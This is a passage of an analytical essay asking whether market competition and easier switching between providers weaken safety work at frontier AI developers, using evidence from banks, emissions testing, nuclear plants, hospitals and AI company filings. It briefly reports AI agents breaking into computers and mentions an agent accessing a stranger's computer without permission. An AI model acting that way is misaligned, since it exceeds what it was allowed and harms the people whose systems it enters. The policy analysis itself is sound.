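Suppose a bank has no capital, pays nothing for its deposits and loses 45 cents of every dollar lent to a borrower who defaults. If it charges an interest rate *r*, it survives as long as the share of loans in default stays below *r*/(*r* + 0.45). The expected defaults below are invented for illustration.

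| Interest rate | Defaults the bank can survive | Expected defaults | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% | 2.0 times |
| 5% | 10% | 4% | 2.5 times |
| 2% | 4.3% | 3% | 1.4 times |

If competition lowers the rate from 10% to 5%, this bank becomes safer, but if it lowers the rate to 2%, the bank becomes more fragile than it was at the start. The risk of failure is therefore U-shaped, and can fall and then rise as more banks enter a market. In a market that is already competitive, more competition tends to add risk.

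Evidence from the United States favors Keeley. States opened their borders to banks from other states at different times in the 1980s and 1990s, and a bank near a state whose banks could now enter its market faced more new competition than a bank farther away. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) used these differences to compare banks under similar local conditions and found that greater competition reduced profits and made banks riskier.

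*Competition and Bank Opacity*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers on the same reforms, found that competition also made banks' accounts more reliable. Banks restated their results less often and manipulated their reserves for bad loans less. So competition seems to have made banks take more risk but hide less, contrary to the expectation that care and openness move together.

The comparison with AI is limited because deposit insurance removed most customers' reason to leave a risky bank, while customers of AI developers have no such guarantee. But people harmed by a model's misuse resemble the deposit insurer, who bears the loss and cannot avoid it by leaving.

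### Inspectors who need customers

Some customers want less safety. In an American vehicle emissions test, a private garage decides whether a car is clean enough to drive, and the driver chooses the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

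Vehicle emissions testing is the clearest case of competition making things worse, and this happened because drivers could easily switch garages. They could easily see whether their car had passed, and they took their business to garages that passed cars, while everyone else breathed the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* argues that the problem is worse where garages can't compete on price, since leniency is then one of the few things left to offer. The main reason for doubt is that the study compares places with many garages to places with few, which may differ in other ways, such as the age of the cars.

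Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the two older agencies' ratings rose as Fitch expanded. Their ratings also corresponded less closely to the risk implied by bond yields and became worse at predicting defaults.

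*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) cites a 2007 memorandum in which the head of Moody's suggested that competition might penalize accurate ratings. Moody's had an interest in saying so, but the data supported it. It is unclear whether Fitch caused the rise in ratings, because it may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no inflation of ratings after accounting for lasting differences between industries.

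If the conflict of interest comes from who hires the inspector, a regulator can change who does the hiring without reducing competition. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. The companies that signed the White House Accord will choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment.

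### Nuclear plants

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that changed hands with those that didn't, and found that safety had if anything improved, though many people had expected the new owners to take less care over it. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more incidents.

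Unsafe events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, and found much smaller effects. With 2008 and 2009 excluded, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. A cautious reading is that competition did not visibly harm safety at these plants and may not have helped it much.

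Reactors earned substantial margins even in a competitive market, because they cost little to run once built and more expensive gas and coal plants often set the price of electricity. For example, if a reactor produced 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earned $30 above its running costs on each, a 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $21.6 million. A regulated utility could pass much of such a loss on to its customers, so it had less reason to prevent shutdowns. Hausman thinks this difference is why the new owners improved maintenance.

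This explanation depends on there being a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, a reactor could keep earning money despite a fault that threatened only the neighbors. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker safety rules, or at a plant that is about to close for good, whose owner has no future profits to protect. Critics of mandates can therefore accept the nuclear evidence, because it shows that a large margin and a strict regulator together kept plants safe, while their worry is about what happens when the margin disappears.

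The result also may not hold in other countries. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, looked at how reliably plants ran after similar reforms around the world. Effects varied widely by country, and the clearest successes were in the United States and Canada. The study measured reliability rather than safety, but reliability is what competition was supposed to improve first.

### English hospitals

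England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition between hospitals more than once, with different rules about prices. Until 2006, family doctors sent most patients to whichever hospital had a contract with the local health authority. From January 2006, doctors had to offer each patient a choice of five hospitals. The government set a fixed price for each treatment and gave patients more information about waiting times and quality. Hospitals could therefore attract patients by improving their service but not by lowering their prices.

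*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals before and after the reform. Hospitals with few neighbors served as the comparison group, because the reform gave their patients little new choice. A 10% drop in a standard index of market concentration was associated with a 2.46% drop in the death rate among heart attack patients, or about a third of a percentage point from an average of 13.2%. Spending did not rise. The study found no such effect between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, which makes it less likely that city hospitals were improving faster anyway.

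The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that heart attack patients' survival rate was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. The figure comes from the version published in 2013.

The effect is surprisingly clear for heart attacks, given that these patients go wherever the ambulance takes them. The most likely explanation is that hospitals trying to attract patients for planned operations became better managed overall, which also helped emergency patients. But the reform had no measurable effect on hospital infections or long waits, and some hospitals gained more control over their budgets in the same years, so it is hard to be sure how much of the improvement came from patients' freedom to choose.

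The same reform had the opposite effect on some other patients. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements after 2006 and made patients wait longer for them. They think the fixed prices were too low, so hospitals lost more money on these operations. A hospital has little reason to attract patients it loses money on. An earlier version of the paper, *Effects of market structure and patient choice on hospital quality*, found no such decline for heart bypass surgery.

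In the NHS's first experiment with competition, in the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with local health authorities, which had very little information about quality. Burgess, Gossage and Propper found in *Competition and Quality* that hospitals in more competitive areas appeared to have higher death rates after heart attacks. A buyer who can see price but not quality will tend to push for a lower price, and a hospital that accepts one has to cut its spending, which can reduce quality.

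### Three questions about the cases

The table shows whether buyers could judge the safety of what they bought, who suffered if safety was poor, and whether a regulator enforced a minimum standard.

| Case | What happened | Could buyers judge safety? | Who bore the harm? | Was there a floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline profits, Rose | Lower profits, more accidents at smaller airlines | Poorly | Passengers and crew | Yes |
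| Airline deregulation, Savage | Death rate kept falling, accident rate leveled off | Poorly | Passengers and crew | Yes |
| Workplaces, Cohn and Wardlaw | Less cash, more injuries | Customers no, workers partly | Workers | Yes, with limited inspection |
| Metal mines, Charles and colleagues | Higher prices, more injuries; more cash, fewer | Customers no, workers partly | Workers | Yes, but mines broke it more when prices rose |
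| Banks, Jiang and colleagues | More competition, more risk | Insured depositors had no need to | Deposit insurer, other creditors, borrowers | Yes |
| Emissions tests, Bennett and colleagues | More competition, more lenient tests | They could judge leniency and wanted it | The public | Yes, but the garages applied it |
| Credit ratings, Becker and Milbourn | More competition, less accurate ratings | Issuers yes, investors poorly | Investors | Weak |
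| Nuclear plants, Hausman | No worse, perhaps safer | No | Workers and neighbors | Yes, with power to close plants |
| Heart attacks after 2006, Gaynor and colleagues | More competition, fewer deaths | Partly | Patients | Yes, and fixed prices |
| Hips and knees after 2006, Moscelli and colleagues | More competition, worse care | Partly | Patients | Yes, and fixed prices |
| Heart attacks in the 1990s, Burgess and colleagues | More competition, more deaths | Hardly | Patients | Yes, but negotiated prices |

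None of the three questions alone separates the cases where competition reduced safety from those where it didn't. If it were enough for patients to see quality, hip and knee care should have improved along with heart attack care, since the same patients had access to the same website. Reactors did not become less safe, even though electricity buyers knew nothing about reactor safety and had no reason to care.

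Harm to people outside the sale is a better warning sign that competition will reduce safety. Competition made things worse in banking and emissions testing, where much of the harm fell on such people. Nuclear plants are the exception, but their regulator could make it very expensive for an owner to endanger the neighbors. In all three hospital cases, however, the harm fell on the patients themselves, and competition went well in only one.

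Nearly every industry in the table had a legal minimum standard, so differences in enforcement may better explain why competition reduced safety in some industries and not others. The aviation and nuclear regulators could ground a fleet or close a plant. Emissions rules were strict on paper, but the garages that applied them were paid by the drivers whose cars they tested.

The cost of a failure to the company also seems to matter. A merchant reactor lost a lot of money when it stopped, whereas a hospital that discouraged hip patients lost only patients it was paid too little to treat. This explanation fits more of the cases than the other three, but I would expect it to, because it came from looking at the results. With 11 cases and four possible explanations, almost any pattern will look convincing. Mines also don't fit it well, because injuries rose even though high metal prices made a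 shutdown more costly.

### Which of these frontier models resemble

Hospitals are probably the best comparison for harms to customers. The retailer wants an agent that handles refunds correctly, just as a patient wants a competent surgeon, and neither can fully check in advance. A retailer that tests models on its own past conversations knows more about quality than English patients did in 2006, while one that compares only prices is like the health authorities of the 1990s. Easier switching should help retailers that test but could hurt those that look only at price, especially because no government fixes the price of AI models and developers can compete by cutting it.

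When a safeguard protects outsiders by blocking something customers want, competition can pressure AI developers to loosen it, much as it pressured garages to be lenient on emissions tests. A security firm that keeps running into a filter has a reason to look for a more permissive developer, just as a driver has a reason to look for a more lenient garage. But the pressure on AI developers should be weaker than it was on the garages, because every driver wants to pass, while most AI customers rarely trigger such filters.

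Most safety work that protects outsiders neither helps nor hurts customers. Factories and banks are closer comparisons for this work, because a company short of money could cut spending on it without anyone in the market objecting. American AI rules don't yet provide a regulator with a record of shutting down whatever it considers unsafe, which is what protected people near nuclear plants. A safety failure also doesn't stop an AI product from earning money. A reactor sells nothing on the day of an emergency shutdown, while OpenAI's traffic on OpenRouter kept growing after it disclosed its agents' break-ins.

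The heart attack result offers some hope, because competition for one group of patients seems to have helped others who weren't choosing a hospital. Competition for customers could likewise lead AI developers to do some work that also protects other people. For example, an agent that reliably stays within its instructions is worth more to the retailer and is also less likely to access a stranger's computer without permission. But testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen doesn't make the model worth more to the retailer, so competition wouldn't encourage that work in the same way.

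### Why no case contains a shared catastrophe

All these studies measure harms that happen often enough to count. Suppose a well-run reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, and competition doubles it. Over ten years, 50 competitive reactors would have about a 10% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 5% under regulation. Most likely, there would be no disaster in either case, so a researcher would see no difference even though the danger had doubled. Hausman has to assume that small incidents and disasters rise and fall together. That assumption is reasonable for fires and emergency shutdowns, but an AI developer could reduce everyday errors in its models while neglecting rare misuse.

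The studies also rely on a comparison group that the harm doesn't reach. When one airline has a crash, researchers can compare it with the others, which keep flying. If an AI model helped cause a pandemic, rival developers and their customers would suffer too, so researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison.

A company has less incentive to be careful when another company's disaster would ruin it too. A careful airline can gain passengers when a careless one crashes. Suppose instead that each of five AI developers adds a 0.1% chance a year of a disaster that would ruin all of them. A developer that halves its own contribution pays the full cost, but lowers the total risk it faces only from about 0.5% to 0.45%. The other four still put it at risk, and customers can't avoid that risk by switching developers.

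Banking crises spread from careless banks to careful ones, but governments can refund depositors and economies eventually recover. Nuclear plant owners have come closer than banks to treating each other's accidents as a common threat. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit that inspects its members' plants. Wolak and Taylor credit it with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. But its founders were mostly regional utilities that did not compete for the same customers. Wolak and Taylor warn that the industry's later restructuring created new conflicts between public safety and owners' finances, and that safety regulation may have to change to deal with them.

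## What pays for safety work at AI companies and whether rivalry has cut it

Critics of mandates assume that easier switching could reduce frontier developers' profit margins, and that safety work depends on those margins. Outsiders mostly had to guess at their size until October 2026, when Anthropic filed an S-1, the document an American company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. The filing shows in some detail how one developer earns and spends its money.

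### A large margin on each query, a thin one overall

Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on the computing needed to answer customers' requests, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) uses the same percentage.

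Yet Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Most of the 85 cents went on developing the next models. Kahn puts spending on computing for research and development at $9.7 billion, or about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Salaries, sales and everything else came to about another 30 cents, so Anthropic spent slightly more than it earned.

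The research figure may be too high. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that all computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and that revenue already compared well with computing costs in the first. But if serving and research together cost $12.1 billion over the half-year, computing cost $6.5 billion in the first quarter, more than the $4.7 billion in revenue that Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Perhaps the $9.7 billion covers all computing, including serving customers. Research would then have taken about 45 cents of each dollar, still three times as much as serving.

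Anthropic added its third quarter in November:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and charges for charitable donations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as attributing its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its first-half net loss of $80.7 billion is much less informative, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that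 convert into shares.

If a mandate forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 5% and customers used no more than before, the company would lose about $850 million a quarter, a third of its adjusted profit. The margin on each query would fall only from 85% to 84%, assuming serving still cost 15 cents per dollar charged at the old prices. A 14% cut, like the one in American toll-free calls, would leave a margin of 83% on each query but eliminate nearly all the adjusted profit.

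Anthropic is already under some pressure of this kind, even without a mandate. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

For critics who worry about funding, the relevant figure is the thin overall margin, because that is what would be left to pay for additional work. The argument that customers discipline developers depends more on the margin per query. When a customer leaves, Anthropic saves the cost of serving them but not its research costs, so in the short run it loses about 85 cents of each dollar that customer paid. In the earlier deterrent formula, a 14% price cut would lower the margin from 85 cents to 71 cents on usage that previously sold for a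 dollar. The share of customers who leave over a safety failure would then have to rise only from 10% to 12% to keep the deterrent equally strong.

This favors supporters of easier switching more than the earlier invented numbers did, but 85 is probably too high. Over several years, Anthropic could shrink its research to match its sales. While Anthropic is short of computing capacity, losing a customer also frees computers that it would otherwise have to rent at a high price.

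### What customers have promised to buy

Businesses that pay by usage brought in about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue. Kahn reports that many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move them to non-cancellable multi-year contracts that offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than it sold in the second quarter.

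Contracts aren't the main source of lock-in today, but that may change. A rule about data formats and interfaces would not help a retailer that had promised to spend $3 million over three years. By 2028, termination penalties, which the EU's Data Act allows, may therefore be a bigger obstacle to switching than any technical format.

Customers also move quickly to better models. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Many of these customers probably upgraded from one Claude to the next, as they did on OpenRouter. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter because its models had become less impressive relative to OpenAI's. If so, customers reacted within months when Anthropic fell behind on quality. Nothing in the accounts suggests that they reacted to safety in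 the same way.

### Money from investors

Anthropic doesn't have to pay for safety work out of sales revenue. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the company sold shares in November at $83 each, above the expected range. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion.

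A mandate that lowered expected profits could still reduce this funding, as critics argue, but the effect on a company in Anthropic's position would probably be small. Suppose investors expected a quarter less profit and valued the company a quarter lower, at $1.125 trillion. To raise the same $81.3 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell about 7.2% of itself instead of 5.4%. The founders would dislike the extra dilution, but it would hardly force them to close a safety team.

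The danger is greater for a company whose growth disappoints. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. If sales fell short, it would have to cut spending where it still could, on staff, outside testing and newer projects. That part of the budget includes safety researchers. But a slump would also leave Anthropic with idle computers it had already paid for. It could lend some to safety researchers at almost no extra cost, or use them to train the next model sooner.

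Anthropic's shareholders have little power to demand cuts to safety work. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must legally balance profit against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust has the right to elect most of the board, and the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements protect safety work only if the people in charge value it. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a competent governance body but not specifically an AI safety one.

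### OpenAI and companies with rich parents

OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI's share sale had slipped to 2027 as of July, and puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at about $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $47 billion a year in May, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so OpenAI's was probably about half of the total or less. Both companies were still losing money in May. OpenAI has also relied heavily on investors, and announced in March 2026 that they had committed $122 billion. We can't say how much a 5% price cut would hurt OpenAI because we don't know its cost of serving customers.

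Google is different, because Gemini's customers don't have to pay for Gemini's safety work. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for its frontier models, so outsiders can't calculate their margin. But Alphabet could double almost any plausible safety budget with little effect on its profit. Meta is in a similar position. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion from investors in June.

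Google's record doesn't fit neatly with the idea that a shortage of money is the main threat to safety work, since that should make Google the most patient of the leading developers. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in a version it called experimental, and published the model card, the accompanying safety document, only some weeks later. That single delay doesn't establish that Google's testing was poor, but it is hard to blame on thin margins.

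### What the companies disclose about safety resources

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. Nolan and the other accounts of its filing don't say how many do safety work, how much computing they use or what they cost. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company told investors much more about dangers to their money than about dangers to everybody else. OpenAI and Google don't publish regular figures for safety spending either. Without such figures, the effect of margins on safety budgets can't be tested directly.

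A published safety budget would also need to define safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count all, half or none of the cost. Counting safety staff will become less useful, because a team of ten with a lot of computing power may soon accomplish more than a team of a hundred with little. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

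In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

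The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total.

OpenAI had eager investors and fast-growing sales during that year, so a general shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. The team lost out to other uses of the same computers. Anthropic's accounts suggest how much money such choices can involve. If it spent even $7 billion on research computing in half a year, moving one-twentieth of that to safety work would provide $350 million. Managers could do this without a higher profit margin if they accepted a slightly slower or weaker next model.

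### Reports of shorter testing

The most direct reports that rivalry has cut safety work concern OpenAI. In the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), employees said that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May 2024 launch date. OpenAI unveiled the model a day before Google's annual developer conference. The company acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

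In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to assess new models, down from months. Some had less than a week to test o3, while one tester had been given six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

Both accounts rely on mostly unnamed sources. Shorter tests also aren't necessarily worse, because a computer can now run in an afternoon what took a team weeks in 2022. But some dangerous abilities appear only when a skilled tester spends a long time looking for them, and automation helps less with that. Nobody has published a comparison showing what the shorter tests missed.

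The sources described a hurry to launch before rivals. This pressure comes from the race for capability, and only indirectly from the risk of losing customers. Even if stored memories had kept ChatGPT users from switching, OpenAI would still have wanted to announce its model before Google's conference. But managers want to be first partly because it wins customers, so the two pressures are hard to separate completely.

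### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards those abilities require. The April 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have actually changed and judge that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to them. It also promises to announce the change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

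Anthropic had already reserved a similar right in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024. It could lower its safeguards if a careless rival had passed the same danger threshold, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

The reasoning is coherent, but if several developers had such a clause, they could lower their safety standards one after another, each correctly saying that it adds little risk. OpenAI's conditions would slow this, though OpenAI judges whether they are met.

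The clause applies when a rival releases a dangerous system, whether or not any customer switches to it. A mandate would hardly affect the clause, because the users who matter here are people seeking help with an attack, and they have few stored memories or refund agents to lose by switching.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a firm commitment to stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that Washington had shown little interest in safety rules and that it is hard to measure whether a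 model has crossed a threshold.

This is the clearest case of a leading developer weakening a safety commitment and citing its rivals as a reason. The commitment was about a future decision, so weakening it doesn't show that Anthropic tested its next model less. Kaplan cited other developers' progress and didn't say that customers had threatened to leave. But customers would have made a pause expensive. Models at least six months old now bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and after six months without a release, it would have had nothing newer to sell.

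Anthropic told investors something similar in October. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get its models to speed up its own research. Rijo reports that Anthropic soon afterward added a warning that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Anthropic's response will be a better test of the revised policy than the policy's wording.

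### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also declined to put a model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

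The restriction didn't visibly hurt the business. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter, and it made its first operating profit. A developer with a long lead has less to lose by waiting, because customers can't get the withheld ability anywhere else. Critics of mandates could fairly cite this as an example of market strength allowing a company to be cautious. But the lead came from a better model, and a portability rule wouldn't have taken it away.

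Anthropic may also have lost little by waiting because it was short of computing capacity and might have struggled to serve a large and popular model to everyone. The program also brought publicity and closer ties with important companies. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, which would have cost it only about $15 million to provide at its usual margin.

The delay lasted about two months. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with the safeguards described earlier. The launch came well before rivals would normally have caught up, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the lead, so customers leaving for a rival model that was equally good at hacking probably didn't force the release. Anthropic may have finished its safeguards or wanted the revenue, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

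### Customers it turns away, and the government

A developer can lose measurable revenue when it enforces safety rules against its own customers. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan's account of the October filing. If that share held for the first nine months, it would amount to $1.7–2.3 billion, not far below the company's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter. Not every violation is dangerous, and the estimate doesn't show how much of this revenue came from people planning serious harm.

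This loss would hurt a company with thin margins more, and such a company might look less hard for violations, as critics of mandates would predict. But switching costs don't affect the loss, because Anthropic ends the relationship regardless of what the customer wants.

The strongest documented pressure on Anthropic to loosen a restriction came from the government. In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over surveillance and autonomous weapons, a district court largely sided with the company in August. A divided appeals panel upheld the "supply-chain risk" label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the fight could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The government can thus put pressure on Anthropic even through customers who don't object to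 the safeguard, and easier switching would make that threat more effective.

### Whether a careful leader raises its rivals' standards

Anthropic's leaders say that a frontier developer can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid looking careless. Their best example is published safety frameworks. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with such policies in 2025.

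The order of events fits the claim, but governments were also pressing companies for safety policies. Britain asked leading developers to describe theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and several released theirs just before the following summit in February 2025. A company that ignored Anthropic's example would still have had to explain to ministers why it had no framework. Imitation may explain why some companies adopted frameworks early. It may also explain much of what the frameworks contain, since many share Anthropic's basic idea of matching safeguards to dangerous abilities.

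Developers can also copy one another's exceptions. Anthropic reserved the right in its policy to relax safeguards after a rival's careless release, and OpenAI later did the same. A safety-minded leader sets an example even when it withdraws a promise, so Anthropic's revision of February 2026 may make it easier for others to drop their own promises.

Competition for staff is a more convincing reason to expect a race to the top than competition for customers. Frontier researchers are scarce, many care about safety, and they know far more than customers do about what happens inside a developer. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that employees who came for its safety mission might leave if they decided it had stopped living up to that mission. An interoperability mandate would not change how easily researchers can change jobs.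 But a developer under severe financial pressure might find it harder to pay the employees who would stay for its safety mission.

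## Whether easier switching speeds up the race

OpenAI hurried to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference, and Anthropic cited its rivals' progress when it gave up its commitment to pause. Both were reacting to competitors, but that doesn't show that easier switching would have made them hurry more. When customers can switch freely, the developer with the best model attracts more of them but also loses them sooner when a rival catches up.

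### What a lead is worth

A lead's value is roughly the share of customers the developer gains from it, multiplied by the number of months they stay. Suppose that under lock-in only 10% of the market moves to a new leader, but those customers stay for 36 months. The lead is then worth 0.10 × 36, or 3.6 months of the whole market's margin. With easy switching, suppose instead that 60% of the market moves, but stays only as long as the lead lasts.

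| Length of the lead | Value with lock-in | Value with easy switching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 9 months | 3.6 | 5.4 |

In this illustration, easier switching makes a lead of less than six months less valuable and a longer one more valuable. The numbers are invented and rest on strong assumptions: the developer earns the same margin per customer in both markets, all customers leave as soon as a rival catches up, and money three years away is worth as much as money next month.

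If easy switching also cut margins by a quarter, a lead would have to last eight months to be worth as much as under lock-in. Impatience shortens the lead required. For a developer that values next year's money at 0.8 of this year's, the locked-in customers are worth only about 2.6, and the break-even point falls to about four and a half months.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months on Raschka's index, while Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. These figures suggest that easier switching would reduce the reward for an ordinary release and increase it for a rare jump in ability. The gaps between closed developers may be smaller than the gap between open-weight and closed models, which would make most leads even shorter.

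The value of a lead also differs from the cost of delaying a release by a month for more testing. In the example, a locked-in market rewards a developer for being first, however briefly. A developer two weeks ahead of its rival would lose the whole 3.6 by testing for another month. With easy switching it would lose two weeks with 60% of the market, or 0.3. (In both markets it might also lose existing customers to the rival.)

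The opposite is true for a developer nine months ahead. Under lock-in, it loses nothing by testing for another month, because it will still be first, but with easy switching it loses 0.6. So easier switching could reduce the pressure to rush in the closest races but increase it for a developer with a long lead, which is in the best position to be careful.

### Rivals that are level

Economists have studied a similar question about ordinary research. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues argued that tougher competition pushes evenly matched firms to innovate but discourages those that have fallen behind.

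Suppose two equally capable developers each earn 30 under lock-in, and either would earn 50 by pulling ahead, a gain of 20. If easy switching makes them undercut each other until each earns 10, pulling ahead would gain either one 40, because it is the only way to escape the price war. A developer that is behind and earns nothing would gain 10 by catching up, compared with 30 under lock-in.

In data on British companies' patents, Aghion and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition where competition was weak and fell where it was already strong. Several frontier developers sell models of similar ability, so the rise in innovation probably matters more for them. Developers that trail them might slow down or give up. But patent counts measure inventive effort, and a developer can work harder without skipping any safety tests, so these results don't show whether competition reduces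 safety.

### The size of the prize and the sensitivity of the contest

Models of races in which the competitors share a danger go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. *Racing to the Precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning.

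In that model, the fastest team wins even if it is only slightly ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds chance and varies how much a small lead improves a competitor's odds. For most of the values tested, races where small leads mattered more were at least as dangerous as races where they mattered less.

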